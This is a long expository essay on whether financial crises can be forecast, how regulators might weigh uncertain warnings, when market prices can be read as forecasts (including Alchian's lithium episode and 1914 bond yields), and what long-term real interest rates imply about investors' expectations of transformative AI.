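William Goetzmann's study of national stock markets is less alarming. Most markets that had doubled in a single year didn't go on to crash, and a crash was only modestly more likely than usual. Part of the difference comes from how the studies define a crash. In *Bubbles for Fama*, a share that rises from 100 to 180 and falls back to 105 counts as a crash, even though someone who bought at 100 has made money.

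Greenwood and his co-authors next tested whether any of eleven characteristics besides the price could separate the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. The run-ups that crashed had more often accelerated towards the end, become more volatile, involved many companies issuing new shares, and favoured young companies over old ones. Heavy trading, which people often take for a sign of a bubble, was equally common in both groups. Several of these characteristics also predicted low returns.

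This counts against Fama more than the crash probabilities do, because he says there is no reliable evidence that declines are predictable. But if you test eleven unrelated characteristics at the usual 5% level, there's a 43% chance that at least one will seem to work by luck. The researchers adjusted for this by allowing about a tenth of their discoveries to be false, and five characteristics still predicted returns in the United States. When they ran the same test abroad, only three of the five predicted returns there too: share issuance, high prices relative to the companies' book value, and high prices relative to earnings in the market as a whole. The 40 run-ups also weren't independent, because four were parts of the technology boom of the late 1990s and several others were parts of the boom of 1929.

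Some economists explain booms and crashes without assuming that investors make mistakes. Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi argue that a new technology can justify very high prices while its profitability is uncertain, and that prices can then fall as investors learn more or as the risk spreads to the whole economy. Their argument could explain a high rate of crashes after run-ups. It fits less well with the finding that returns were low after volatility rose, since investors should demand higher returns when risk increases.

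Investors could hardly have made money from these patterns over one year. Over two years or more, an investor who left an industry when the warning signs appeared would have done better than one who stayed, especially if she moved into Treasury bills rather than other shares. But she would have needed to know in advance which signs to watch. A rule that pays off only over two years, and sometimes fails, is also far from a formula that forecasts next week's crash. These results weaken Fama's statement about the evidence but not Lucas's argument about the formula.

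Lucas would also expect such patterns to fade once investors read about them, and there is evidence that they do. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff reported that the returns from using 97 published ways of predicting which shares would do better than others were 58% lower after publication, though some of that drop occurred because the original patterns were partly luck. Traders can use most of those patterns every month. Large credit booms and doublings in a whole industry's share prices are much rarer, so traders get few chances to learn from them. It may take several more booms, perhaps including the present one in AI shares, to find out whether these patterns fade too.

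## Does the argument excuse economists, or tell regulators to wait?

Fast growth in debt and asset prices preceded many banking crises, and economists had published on the pattern before 2008. Those who missed the crisis therefore can't excuse themselves simply by saying that share prices are hard to forecast. A month after Lucas's article, Krugman (2009) argued in *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?* that belief in efficient markets had blinded most economists to a huge housing bubble. He called the failure to predict the crisis "the least of the field's problems". He was more troubled that economists had hardly considered that such a collapse could happen.

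Krugman's best evidence is what economists said about house prices. In 2004 Alan Greenspan thought a severe national distortion of prices very unlikely. Ben Bernanke said in 2005 that the increases largely reflected strong fundamentals. Fama argued in 2007 that buyers compare house prices carefully because a house is usually their biggest investment. Krugman answers with a joke by the economist Larry Summers about researchers who find that a two-quart bottle of ketchup costs twice as much as a one-quart bottle, and conclude that the ketchup market is perfectly efficient. Similarly, if every house in a city is overpriced by 40%, buyers won't discover it by comparing them.

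But market efficiency gave nobody a reason to be calm. If public information can't show that prices are about to fall, it can't show that they are safe either. Krugman's own account of a 2005 conference in Greenspan's honour also complicates his claim that the hypothesis led to complacency. Raghuram Rajan, an economist from the University of Chicago, the home of efficient-market research, warned there that the financial system was taking on dangerous risks. Almost everyone present mocked him, and Summers, who had made fun of that research in his ketchup joke, called the warnings misguided. Complacency was clearly widespread, but Krugman doesn't show that the hypothesis caused it.

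John Cochrane, another Chicago economist, replied ten days later in *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?* (2009). He pointed out that the hypothesis predicts that nobody can tell where markets are going, so its supporters' failure to foresee a crash can't discredit it. He also noted that it doesn't imply that prices will be stable. He is right about both, but the failure isn't much evidence for the hypothesis either, since economists who had never thought about banks would have failed in the same way.

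Cochrane also says that the crisis was close to a classic bank run, and that economists had spent a generation working out why runs happen and how guarantees encourage banks to take risks. This excuses economists less than he thinks, because if they understood runs so well, more of them should have asked in 2006 which institutions were vulnerable to one. The efficient-markets hypothesis can't explain why they didn't, because it is about prices, and a bank's reliance on short-term borrowing isn't a price.

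Colander, Föllmer and colleagues (2009) argue in *The Financial Crisis and the Systemic Failure of Academic Economics* that researchers built models that left out crises by design, and then gave the public little warning of the models' limits. This charge doesn't depend on whether crises can be forecast. One of their examples is the crash of 1987. Many investors were using programs that sold shares automatically as prices fell, to limit their losses. This is safe for one small investor, but when many did it together, their sales pushed prices down further and triggered more sales.

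Colander and his co-authors want an ethical code that would oblige economists to explain such weaknesses. They are less convincing about motives when they infer that financial engineers must have known their models were fragile because such people are extremely bright. Intelligence is weak evidence of that knowledge. But Lucas's argument doesn't answer the main complaint, because telling a bank that its risk model was fitted to calm years doesn't require a forecast.

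### Risks without dates

The economist David Levine put the defence most strongly in HuffPost, where he argued that sound theory itself implies that no one can reliably predict a crisis. His reasoning is the same as Lucas's, but he adds that theory allows probabilistic forecasts, such as a 3% chance of a crash on 28 October.

Levine presumably chose 3% only as an illustration, but it would be an enormous risk for a single day. A 3% risk on each of the 21 trading days in a month would mean a 47% chance of a crash within the month. His theory therefore excuses economists who failed to give a date, but not anyone who failed to notice that the risk was high.

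Levine's other example has the same gap. If someone had predicted that a Libyan revolution would end with Muammar Gaddafi's death on a particular day, Gaddafi would have fled beforehand. Levine says the revolution would still have succeeded, sooner and with less bloodshed. So the forecast of the date fails, but the more important forecast, that the regime would fall, comes true.

In Noahpinion (2012), the economist Noah Smith replied to Levine that policymakers mostly want conditional forecasts, of the form "unless you do X, there will be a crisis". Suppose everyone knows that a share will be worth 100 if the government acts and 70 if it doesn't, and traders think it equally likely to do either. The share trades at 85, the average of the two values, and nobody can profit from the forecast without knowing what the government will do. If traders were sure the government would do nothing, the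 price would drop to 70 at once and Lucas's argument would hold.

Kay accepts that nobody could have had an objective basis for predicting that Lehman would fail on 15 September, because people would have acted on the prediction and Lehman would have failed immediately. But he objects to treating exceptions to market efficiency as unimportant. An oil rig or a nuclear reactor can fail even when almost all its parts work as intended, and he thinks the credit market failed this way in 2008. In a longer essay, *The Map Is Not the Territory*, he asks how anyone could know before a future crisis that the exceptions will be too small to matter. He doesn't say how an economist should have measured the market's fragility, but his comparison suggests looking for it, as an inspector can find a faulty valve without knowing when it will fail.

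Earthquakes are an even better comparison. Seismologists can't predict the day a fault will slip, but they know that strain builds up along it, and they use the record of past earthquakes to help estimate the chance of a large one over the coming decades. That estimate is enough for an engineer designing a bridge. Earthquakes also show that an event can be impossible to date for reasons unrelated to efficient markets, since betting on an earthquake doesn't change when it happens.

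*Ping Chen's Comments on Robert Lucas* (Chen 2009) made a similar objection the day after Lucas's article appeared. Overreaction and delayed feedback can produce chaos, in which tiny differences grow until nobody can forecast the path, while large swings become more likely. Economists dispute whether markets are chaotic in this sense. But if they are, failed forecasts of crashes are weak evidence about whether prices were right.

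The comparison with earthquakes overstates how much economists can learn from past crises, because bankers keep finding new ways to borrow, while a fault changes very slowly. It also understates what regulators can do. A building code can't make an earthquake less likely, but requiring banks to have more capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) makes them less likely to fail.

### Who predicted it?

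The British Academy held a forum in June 2009 to answer the Queen's question about why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. Besley and Hennessy (2009) wrote to her in *The Global Financial Crisis* that many people had foreseen the crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. The Bank for International Settlements and the Bank of England had both issued warnings. One large British bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers, but such managers mostly studied particular loans and products and lost sight of the danger to the whole system. Besley and Hennessy blamed a "failure of the collective imagination".

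Dirk Bezemer, an economist at Groningen, searched for people who had foreseen the financial crisis in *No One Saw This Coming* (2009). He found twelve who had explained their reasoning, linked a fall in property prices to a recession, made the forecast publicly themselves, and given some timing. Fred Harrison, a British commentator, wrote in 2005 that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or in early 2008. Wynne Godley wrote in 2006 that slower growth in household debt would bring a sustained "growth recession" in the United States before 2010. These are good forecasts, and they don't contradict Lucas, because they concern housing and output rather than a sudden fall in share prices.

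Bezemer knew that some of the twelve might just have been lucky. He argues that lucky guessers would have had varied reasons, or none, whereas his forecasters all tracked debts and balance sheets and distinguished financial wealth from real assets. This is some evidence against luck, but people who share a theory can also share a tendency to be pessimistic. If 500 commentators each had a 5% chance of announcing a housing-led recession whatever the evidence, about 25 would have done so. We can't tell whether twelve is a lot without knowing how many people made similar forecasts that failed, and Bezemer looked only for forecasts that came true.

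Some of the twelve look weaker on inspection. Kurt Richebächer was already predicting in 2001 that a housing bubble would collapse and cause a deep recession. Stephen Keen wrote in 2006 that Australia might already be in recession, but over the next few years it never had the two successive quarters of falling output that usually define one.

Cochrane applies Fama's complaint about celebrated forecasters to Robert Shiller, who had warned for years about house prices. Cochrane says it is no wiser to listen to Shiller because he was right last time than it was to listen to Greenspan because he had been right several times. Tully reports that in December 2013 Shiller told Der Spiegel he found the boom in American shares most concerning. Shares rose over the next few years, but Shiller had said only that a bubble could be developing, so it's hard to say whether he was wrong.

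Another problem is that someone who expected trade imbalances to end badly could claim to have been right in 2008, although the crisis came through the banks. Columbia University's *Macroeconomics Predicted the Wrong Crisis* describes how sharply economists had focused on the "China problem" and on national balances of payments.

To settle the matter, forecasters would have to define an event beforehand and register a probability for it every year, and somebody would have to record the failures as well as the successes. One common score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with a crisis counted as 1 and no crisis as 0, so lower scores are better. The table shows three invented forecasters over 25 years with one crisis.

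| Forecast each year | Score if the crisis comes in a year of high warning | Score if it comes in another year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% every year | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| 4% every year | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 30% in three years, 1% in the rest | 0.027 | 0.050 |

The permanent pessimist scores terribly even though he predicted the crisis. The third forecaster beats a constant 4% forecast if the crisis comes in one of her three warning years and loses to it otherwise. Because her result depends on a single event, one country's record can't show whether she has any skill. If she covered 42 countries, each with a 4% chance of a crisis per year, she could expect about 17 crises in a decade, although many might happen together and so provide less evidence.

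Levine prefers to judge public rules rather than individual forecasters, because anyone can check a rule against past data, while a forecaster may just be lucky and will eventually die. The R-zone is such a rule, but it still needs a record of forecasts made after its publication.

### When is a warning worth acting on?

Lucas joked that governments couldn't afford anyone able to spot bubbles. A regulator doesn't need such a person. She doesn't have to beat the market or even think that prices are wrong, because she is weighing losses that share prices leave out. Shareholders in a failed bank can lose only what they put in, but its borrowers lose their credit, other firms lose customers and workers lose jobs. She should act when

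p × L > C,

where p is the chance of a crisis, L is the part of the loss that her action would prevent, and C is the cost of acting. Dividing C by L gives the lowest probability at which it is worth acting.

Suppose a crisis would cost a country 20% of one year's GDP. The costs and savings in this table are invented and cover three years.

| Measure | Cost (% of a year's GDP) | Loss prevented if a crisis comes (% of a year's GDP) | Worth doing if the chance of a crisis exceeds |
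|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect banks more closely and plan for failures | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Make banks raise more capital | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Raise interest rates enough to end the boom | 4 | 5 | 80% |

At the 45% risk that followed the business R-zone, the first two measures are worthwhile and the third isn't. If the regulator demanded more capital after 100 such warnings, she would be wrong 55 times, but she would spend 100% of a year's GDP in total and save 225%. Lucas compared acting in 2007 to turning off the road because an oncoming car might swerve, which fairly describes the third measure, but the first two are more like slowing down.

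She may also find it easier to judge L than p. *Learning to live with not-so-efficient markets* argues that the crisis gave little new evidence about how far prices stray from fundamentals, and mainly showed the damage this can do, especially when people have borrowed heavily. An official doesn't need to know whether houses are overpriced to work out that a 20% fall in prices would bankrupt the lenders.

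The opposing case is that officials will get all this wrong. Cochrane argues that the case for free markets never depended on their being perfect, only on government control being worse. Regulators missed the crisis too, they are as prone to error as bankers, and the industries they supervise can capture them. In a follow-up letter to the Queen, Besley and Hennessy quote a complaint that the Bank of England had concentrated on monetary policy and pared back its financial stability wing. Before 2008 most officials also thought it better to clean up after a bubble than to prevent one. They had some reason to think so, since the United States had more or less avoided a recession after the technology crash of 2000.

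These objections can change whether the regulator should act. Suppose the capital requirement works only half the time, so that it prevents a loss of 2.5% of GDP on average rather than 5%. Suppose also a 10% chance that it takes effect just as a downturn begins, so that banks cut lending and the country loses another 5%. That risk raises the expected cost of the requirement from 1% to 1.5%. The regulator should then act only if the chance of a crisis is above 60%, so a 45% warning is no longer enough. The case for acting thus depends at least as much on how well the measure works as on how well anyone can forecast.

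A permanent capital requirement doesn't depend on forecasting when a crisis will come. According to CFA Institute, Fama said in 2012 that regulators basically need to raise capital requirements until bank debt is riskless. If a crisis begins within three years about 12% of the time, and higher capital would prevent a loss of 5% of GDP, a permanent requirement is worth having as long as it costs less than 0.6% of a year's GDP every three years. If it costs more, forecasts become useful again, because they show when the extra capital is worth its cost. Officials would also have to keep a permanent rule in force during a boom, when borrowers have cheap credit, bankers have large bonuses and the government has high tax revenues.

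## When can a market price be read as a forecast?

A regulator deciding whether banks need more capital has to know the chance of a crisis. If the efficient-market hypothesis is right, she is unlikely to estimate it better than investors with their own money at stake, but she may be able to infer their estimate from the prices they pay. Anyone who declines to bet against market prices because of the hypothesis therefore also has a reason to read those prices as forecasts.

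Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices bring together knowledge scattered among many people. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, trace the idea to him and call it an established view in financial economics. But even a perfectly efficient price is not a probability, so reading a forecast from it is harder than it sounds.

### From a price to a probability

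Suppose a contract pays $1 if a banking crisis begins within a year and nothing otherwise. Everybody agrees that the chance is 10%, so they expect the contract to pay 10 cents on average. Most people would still pay more than 10 cents for it, because the dollar arrives when they may have lost a job or their savings.

Suppose an extra dollar is worth twice as much to people in a crisis as in a calm year. Suppose also that interest is zero, so a certain dollar next year costs $1 today. Let m be what people will pay today for each unit of probability of getting a dollar in a calm year, and 2m the same for a crisis. Then

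0.9m + 0.1 × 2m = 1,

which makes m about 0.91 and 2m about 1.82. The crisis contract costs 0.1 × 1.82, or about 18 cents.

The numbers 0.91 and 1.82 are the two values of the stochastic discount factor, the weight that the market puts on a unit of future payoff in each possible state. It is high in states where people are poor and low where they are rich. If M is this weight and X is what an asset pays, the price of any asset is

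P = E[M × X].

Shares pay most when M is low, which is why they carry a risk premium.

The 18% that one reads directly off the crisis contract is the market-implied probability. (With positive interest, one first divides by the price of a certain dollar.) Economists also call it the risk-neutral probability, because it would equal the true one if investors didn't mind risk. In general, if the true probability is p and a dollar is worth k times as much when the event happens, the market-implied probability is

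q = kp / (1 − p + kp).

A reader who sees only q has to guess k to recover p. The table shows this calculation for a price of 18 cents.

| Value of a dollar if the event happens, compared with its value otherwise | True probability behind a price of 18 cents |
|---|---|
| Half | 31% |
| The same | 18% |
| Twice | 10% |
| Five times | 4% |

Economists usually start from consumption when they estimate k. They often assume that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/cᵞ, where c is consumption and γ measures how much people dislike risk. If γ is 2, a crisis has to cut consumption by 29% to double the value of an extra dollar. A cut of 5% would make k only 1.1, and the contract would cost 11 cents. So the distortion may be small for an ordinary recession and large for a depression, but its size depends on γ, and economists disagree about the value of γ.

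When an event would make people richer, the price is too low as a forecast rather than too high. In the extreme case, a contract that pays only if everyone is dead is worth nothing, however likely that event is, because nobody could collect.

All of this is consistent with an efficient market. Whoever sells the crisis contract at 18 cents makes 8 cents on average, which is fair compensation for providing insurance. The contract is correctly priced, but its price is nearly double the true probability of a crisis.

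Watching changes in the price instead of its level helps if k stays the same. Suppose the contract rises from 18 to 25 cents. If k is still 2, the chance of a crisis has risen from 10% to about 14%. But the chance may still be 10%, with k having risen to 3 because people now expect a crisis to hurt more. The price change fits both explanations, so the joint-hypothesis problem remains.

### Oranges and elections

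The problem of k nearly disappears for events that don't affect most people's incomes, such as frost in Florida. Frost can ruin much of the orange crop, so traders in orange juice futures have good reason to study the weather. In a well-known 1984 paper, Richard Roll found that movements in the futures price helped to predict the errors in the National Weather Service's temperature forecasts, so traders knew something that the forecasters had missed. Bond and his co-authors cite the paper as suggesting that the futures predict the weather better than the Service does, which is a little stronger than what Roll found. Roll also found that weather explained only a small part of the movement in the price, so somebody who saw the price jump couldn't safely conclude that frost was coming.

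Elections allow a more direct test. The University of Iowa runs small research markets in which some contracts pay according to a candidate's share of the vote. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz compared these prices with 964 national polls from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The price was closer to the final result than the poll 74% of the time, and it did especially well more than 100 days before the vote.

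I'd put less weight on the 74% than its precision suggests. The 964 comparisons cover only five elections, and a raw poll is a weak benchmark because it measures how people would vote on the day it is taken, and early leads tend to shrink. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien found that polls corrected for this predicted better than the market. I think the prices were decent forecasts, about as good as a competent analyst could make from public polls.

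### Alchian and the hydrogen bomb

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research organization that worked for the American military. He wanted to know which metal the new hydrogen bomb used as fuel, but the engineers wouldn't tell him. So he looked up the producers of each candidate metal in a government yearbook and asked a broker for their share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had climbed, while the others had changed little. Alchian circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", and two days later RAND told him to withdraw it.

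He was right about lithium. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested its first bomb with solid lithium fuel at Bikini Atoll, and the explosion was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected.

The memorandum is lost, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) rebuilds the analysis from old newspapers. The prices differ somewhat from Alchian's recollection of a rise from $2 or $3 in August 1953 to about $13 in December. In the newspapers, the shares fell to $3.50 in mid-September and ended the year at $5.125, slightly below their price at the start of the year. They stood at $8.875 just before the test and first reached $13 about three weeks after it. They returned 461% in 1954, compared with 43% for the Dow Jones index and between 61% and 64% for the three rival producers that Newhard followed.

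Most of that rise came too late to show that investors had discovered a secret. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs, and on 28 January 1954 the Wall Street Journal called it the key to a new top-secret bomb. The relevant evidence is from late 1953, and Struby tested it formally in *Explosive returns* (2024). He estimated each share's normal return from the first seven months of 1953 and measured how far later returns departed from it. Lithium Corporation's cumulative abnormal return was statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December, apart from a dip at the end of November.

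This result is sensitive to the choice of baseline period. When Struby ended the baseline in June instead of July, the result passed only a looser test. When he added most of 1954 to the baseline, the abnormal returns were generally insignificant until the end of March. The price may also have risen because people who knew about the company's profits early were buying. On 30 November, the company reported that its nine-month profit had risen from $16,446 to $113,071.

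Alchian had an easy question to answer. He already knew that the government was building a bomb and that the fuel was probably one of four metals, so he only had to compare four shares, and market-wide movements didn't affect the comparison. Suppose that all four metals seemed equally likely at first, and that the share price of the right metal's producer had a 40% chance of rising as Lithium Corporation's did, while each of the others had a 10% chance. Seeing only Lithium Corporation's shares rise would then increase the probability that lithium was the fuel from 25% to 67%, which is good evidence but leaves a one in three chance of being wrong. We also probably wouldn't have heard of an economist who wrongly picked beryllium on similar evidence.

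He also had a company to watch that was small and specialized enough for a bomb-fuel contract to move its shares noticeably. Westinghouse produced thorium, another of the candidates, but was too large and diversified for that.

### Bond prices before two world wars

The historian Niall Ferguson (2008), in *Earning from History?*, looked for signs in market prices that investors expected the First World War. Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914, and Austria declared war on Serbia a month later. The table shows the yields on three governments' bonds, in percent a year. A bond's yield rises when its price falls.

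| Date in 1914 | Britain | Germany | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33 | 3.90 | 4.71 |
| 10 July | 3.30 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| 17 July | 3.29 | 3.92 | 4.94 |
| 24 July | 3.33 | 3.95 | 5.00 |
| 31 July | 3.55 | 4.11 | 5.13 |

Austrian bonds weakened by the middle of July, but British yields were no higher on 24 July than before the assassination. *The Times* had first mentioned on 22 July that the Balkan crisis might have financial consequences. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and stayed closed until January.

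Ferguson concludes that the war surprised investors. Because the financiers of the City of London were sophisticated and well connected, he also doubts the many historians who describe the war as the likely result of decades of rising tension. His reasoning treats the market price as a forecast and assumes that the forecast was good.

But the British yields don't support so strong a conclusion. By the end of 1914, British government bonds had lost 9.3% of their price. If investors in June had expected a war to cost them that much and had given it a 10% chance, the price would have been only 0.9% lower and the yield 3.36% instead of 3.33%. The yield had moved by more than that during June for no obvious reason, so a 10% chance of such a war would have been undetectable. By 1920, the war had cost holders of these bonds 46% after inflation. If investors had foreseen that loss, a 10% chance of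 war would have raised the yield to about 3.49%, which would have been easy to notice. The flat yields therefore show that investors didn't expect a large loss from war. They may have thought war was unlikely, or that it would be short and cheap.

Ferguson prefers a third possibility, taken from John Maynard Keynes, that people knew a great war could happen but had no basis for assigning it a probability. If so, the price contained no forecast.

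Investors in London had also grown calmer about politics. Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, found that political events moved bond prices there much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. Some of this calm was probably justified. *Financial Globalization and Emerging Market Bond Prices* finds that riskier countries could borrow so cheaply before the war partly because their economic fundamentals had improved, though this leaves an important part of the change in their borrowing costs unexplained.

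Prices gave far more warning of the Second World War. German bonds fell in London almost from the day Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. French bonds began to slide in 1935, before German troops entered the Rhineland. Ferguson thinks that investors had learned from the losses of 1914 to 1923, so they were watching for war and knew which bonds it would ruin. Even so, someone reading these prices in 1933 would have struggled to separate the risk of war from the risk of default, because many governments defaulted during the Depression for reasons unrelated to war.

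### What to check first

These cases suggest four conditions for reading a price as a forecast of an event:

- People trade an asset whose payoff depends heavily on the event, as Lithium Corporation's did and Westinghouse's didn't.
- Some traders know something about the event, have the capital to act on it, and can expect to earn back the cost of finding out, as Grossman and Stiglitz required.
- The payoff comes within a period that those traders care about.
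- The reader knows how the event would change the price, including what it would do to the value of money.

The second condition is less strict than it seems. Traders on the Iowa markets could stake no more than $500 each, yet the prices were useful, presumably because polls are free and some people enjoy betting on elections. Investors had far more money in British government bonds in 1914, but that didn't help bond prices forecast the war if the people trading didn't know what ministers in Vienna and St Petersburg would do.

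The third condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if some event has happened by then. The true chance is 30%, but most traders think it is 20%. With interest at 5% and no adjustment for risk, the contract costs about 12 cents. A trader who knows the true chance can expect to earn 9.3% a year by holding it, only 4.3 points more than a safe bond pays. If the contract paid out next month, she could expect to earn about 50% in a month from the same mistake. She might do better on the ten-year contract if other traders adopted her view early, but she can't count on that. Prices can therefore be quite accurate about next month and still contain large errors about distant events.

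### When officials act on the price

A price can meet all four conditions and still mislead a regulator, because traders also try to forecast what she will do. Suppose she wants to rescue any bank whose shares would be worth less than $50 without her help, and a rescue adds $20 to their value. Traders know each bank's condition, but she knows only the share price. If traders expect a rescue, a weak bank's shares that would be worth $40 without one will trade at $60, the same price as the shares of a sound bank that are worth $60 with no rescue expected.

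She can't tell them apart. If she decides to rescue banks that trade at $60, she will rescue the sound one too. If she decides not to, the weak bank's shares drop to $40, which reveals that it needs help. But then traders expect her to help, and the price goes back to $60. No price for the weak bank is consistent with her policy, just as no published forecast could be correct when a regulator forced banks to raise capital at 30%. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, calls this a "hall-of-mirrors" effect.

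Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found the same difficulty in central banking. Some economists had proposed that a central bank should adjust its policy until private forecasts of inflation, including those implicit in asset prices, matched its target. If the target is 2% and the policy works perfectly, private forecasts will be 2% whatever has happened to the economy, so the bank can't learn from them how much to adjust. Bernanke and Woodford showed that strict targeting of private forecasts typically leaves no consistent set of expectations. They concluded that these forecasts may be useful but that a central bank ultimately needs its own model of the economy.

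Bond and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about share prices. In the example, the regulator could tell the two banks apart if her own estimate of each bank's value was always within $10 of the truth. A price of $60 together with an estimate of $45 would mean that the bank was really worth $40. If her estimates are somewhat worse, she may misread the price and act too often or too seldom. If they are very poor, the price can't make up for them. So market prices are most useful to officials who already know a good deal, which weakens the case for replacing bank inspectors with share prices.

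Prices become hard to read only when the official's action helps the asset's owners. If she instead closed weak banks and sold their assets cheaply, costing shareholders $20, the weak bank would trade at $20 and the sound one at $60, and she could easily tell them apart by price.

A regulator can remedy this by following the prices of a bank's debt as well as its shares, or by publishing what she knows. She can also let people trade a contract that pays $1 if she intervenes. The contract would cost nearly $1 for a weak bank and almost nothing for a sound one, so she could tell them apart by reading its price together with the share price.

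A market price can also become less informative when officials rely on it. *Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) considers speculators who dislike risk. When officials act on their own information, they limit the speculators' losses in bad times, so the speculators trade more and the price reflects more of what they know. Officials who rely more on the price provide less of this protection, and the speculators trade less, which makes the price less informative.

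This is less of a problem for an outsider who only wants to know what will happen. In the example, $60 is a good forecast of what the weak bank's shares will be worth, taking the possible rescue into account. But the regulator needs a forecast of what would happen without a rescue, and $60 is a poor one. Likewise, a low price for a crisis contract may mean that the banks are sound, or that traders trust her to step in. If she does nothing because the price is low, she may be withholding the intervention that was the only reason for the low price.

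## What would transformative AI do to real interest rates?

A market price is easiest to read as a forecast of an event when the event would move the price a long way in a known direction. *AGI and the EMH* (Halperin, Mazlish and Chow 2023), a blog post from January 2023, argued that long-term real interest rates are such a price for transformative AI. The real interest rate is what a lender earns after expected inflation. Anyone can look it up for government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, such as US TIPS.

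The post claims that these rates would be very high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether they thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone. The rates were low, so either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or the bond market was badly wrong. Later that year Chow, Halperin and Mazlish expanded the post into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Economists now cite a 2026 version called *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

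### Rich or dead

People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save this year, because an extra dollar will mean less to them then. People who expect to be dead by then have even less reason. If most people think this way, few want to lend and many want to borrow, so the interest rate rises until lending is attractive again.

To put this in a formula, let ρ be impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. Let g be the growth of consumption and δ the chance that humanity dies out in a given year. As with the crisis contract, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/cᵞ, where c is consumption. A dollar lent today returns 1 + r dollars next year. The lender is alive to spend them with probability 1 − δ, and each is then worth 1/(1 + g)ᵞ as much to her as a dollar today. She is indifferent between lending and spending when

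(1 + r)(1 − δ) = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)ᵞ.

If interest and growth compound continuously, this simplifies to

r = ρ + γg + δ.

Economists call the formula without its last term the Ramsey rule. Chow and his co-authors use an impatience of 1% and a γ of 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, their benchmark for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. If growth stays at 2% but humanity has a 10% chance of dying out each year, the rate is about 13%. Real rates never went above 5% in the data Chow, Halperin and Mazlish collected for the post.

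The argument is appealing mainly because expecting either growth or extinction pushes real interest rates up. Share prices are harder to interpret, since hopes of growth may raise them while fear of extinction lowers them.

The formula works only for long-term rates. Over a few years, a central bank fighting inflation can hold real rates high and slow growth, which is the opposite of the relationship in the formula. Very short rates are also no guide to the distant future, because in the formula a one-year rate depends only on growth and danger in the coming year. It would be low even if everyone knew that growth would explode in 2040. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) nonetheless calls a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with human-level AI arriving in the next 20 years. The 30-year rate, which the paper puts at 1.6% in May 2023, is better evidence.

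### How sure would investors have to be?

When people are certain about the future, the yield on a 30-year bond is the average of the short-term rates over its life. Suppose everyone knows that growth will be 2% for 15 years and then jump to 30%. Short-term rates will be 3% for the first 15 years and 31% for the next 15, so the bond yields 17%.

Now suppose that the jump has only a 20% chance of happening, and that growth otherwise stays at 2%. Investors average what the bond is worth to them in each case, weighted by its probability. A promise of $1 in 30 years is worth 40.7 cents today if there is no jump and 0.6 cents if there is one. With a 20% chance of a jump it is worth about 33 cents, and a bond at that price yields 3.7%. Averaging the two yields instead would give 5.8%, which is too high.

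The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities and for extinction, which makes the bond worthless to everyone.

| Chance of the event within 30 years | 30-year real yield if the event is a jump to 30% growth after 15 years | 30-year real yield if the event is extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 10% | 3.35% | 3.35% |
| 20% | 3.73% | 3.74% |
| 50% | 5.26% | 5.31% |
| 80% | 8.17% | 8.36% |
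| 90% | 10.25% | 10.68% |

The two columns are almost the same because the jump would leave people about 67 times richer after 30 years than they would otherwise have been. They would have so little use for the bond's dollar that it might as well go unpaid. An event with probability p therefore can't add more than

−ln(1 − p)/T

to the yield on a bond that matures in T years, however large γ is. For a 20% chance and 30 years, the limit is 0.74 percentage points.

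The test can therefore rule out a confident expectation of explosive growth much better than a belief that it is possible but unlikely. If investors were sure of explosive growth, the real yield would be 17%, which would be obvious. If they gave it one chance in five, the yield would be about 0.7 points above normal, and it often moves by more than that for other reasons. According to Chow and colleagues, the American 30-year real rate rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year.

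Shorter bonds are more sensitive to an early jump in growth. If growth has a 20% chance of jumping to 30% in five years, a ten-year bond should yield 4.6%, or 1.6 points more than usual. This is consistent with the post's claim that markets are "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines, of zero to ten years. The post also puts the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's probabilities into a model and finds that rates should have been substantially higher than they were. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was 2040 by then, which implies a better than even chance within 30 years. According to the table, an investor who agreed with her would have wanted a yield of more than 5%.

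With no chance of transformative AI, the formula gives a rate of 3%, but the 30-year rate averaged 0.7% in 2022. Taken literally, this would imply that transformative AI had a negative probability. Economists have long known that simple versions of the formula give rates that are too high. One reason is that people also save in case they lose their jobs or fall ill, which lowers the rate at any given level of growth. Chow and colleagues point out that in the simplest model with such risks, an extra point of growth still raises the rate by as much as it does without them.

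To infer the chance of transformative AI from bond yields, a reader has to compare the actual rate with what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. If her estimate of that normal 30-year rate could be one percentage point too high, she can't tell whether yields reflect no chance of transformative AI or a 26% chance.

### Do rates rise with growth?

Economists who studied long historical records had found little sign that real rates rise with growth. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, using American data that mostly began in 1890, did not find that real rates were higher when productivity grew faster. Claudio Borio and his co-authors also doubted that growth and other real forces explain the history of rates.

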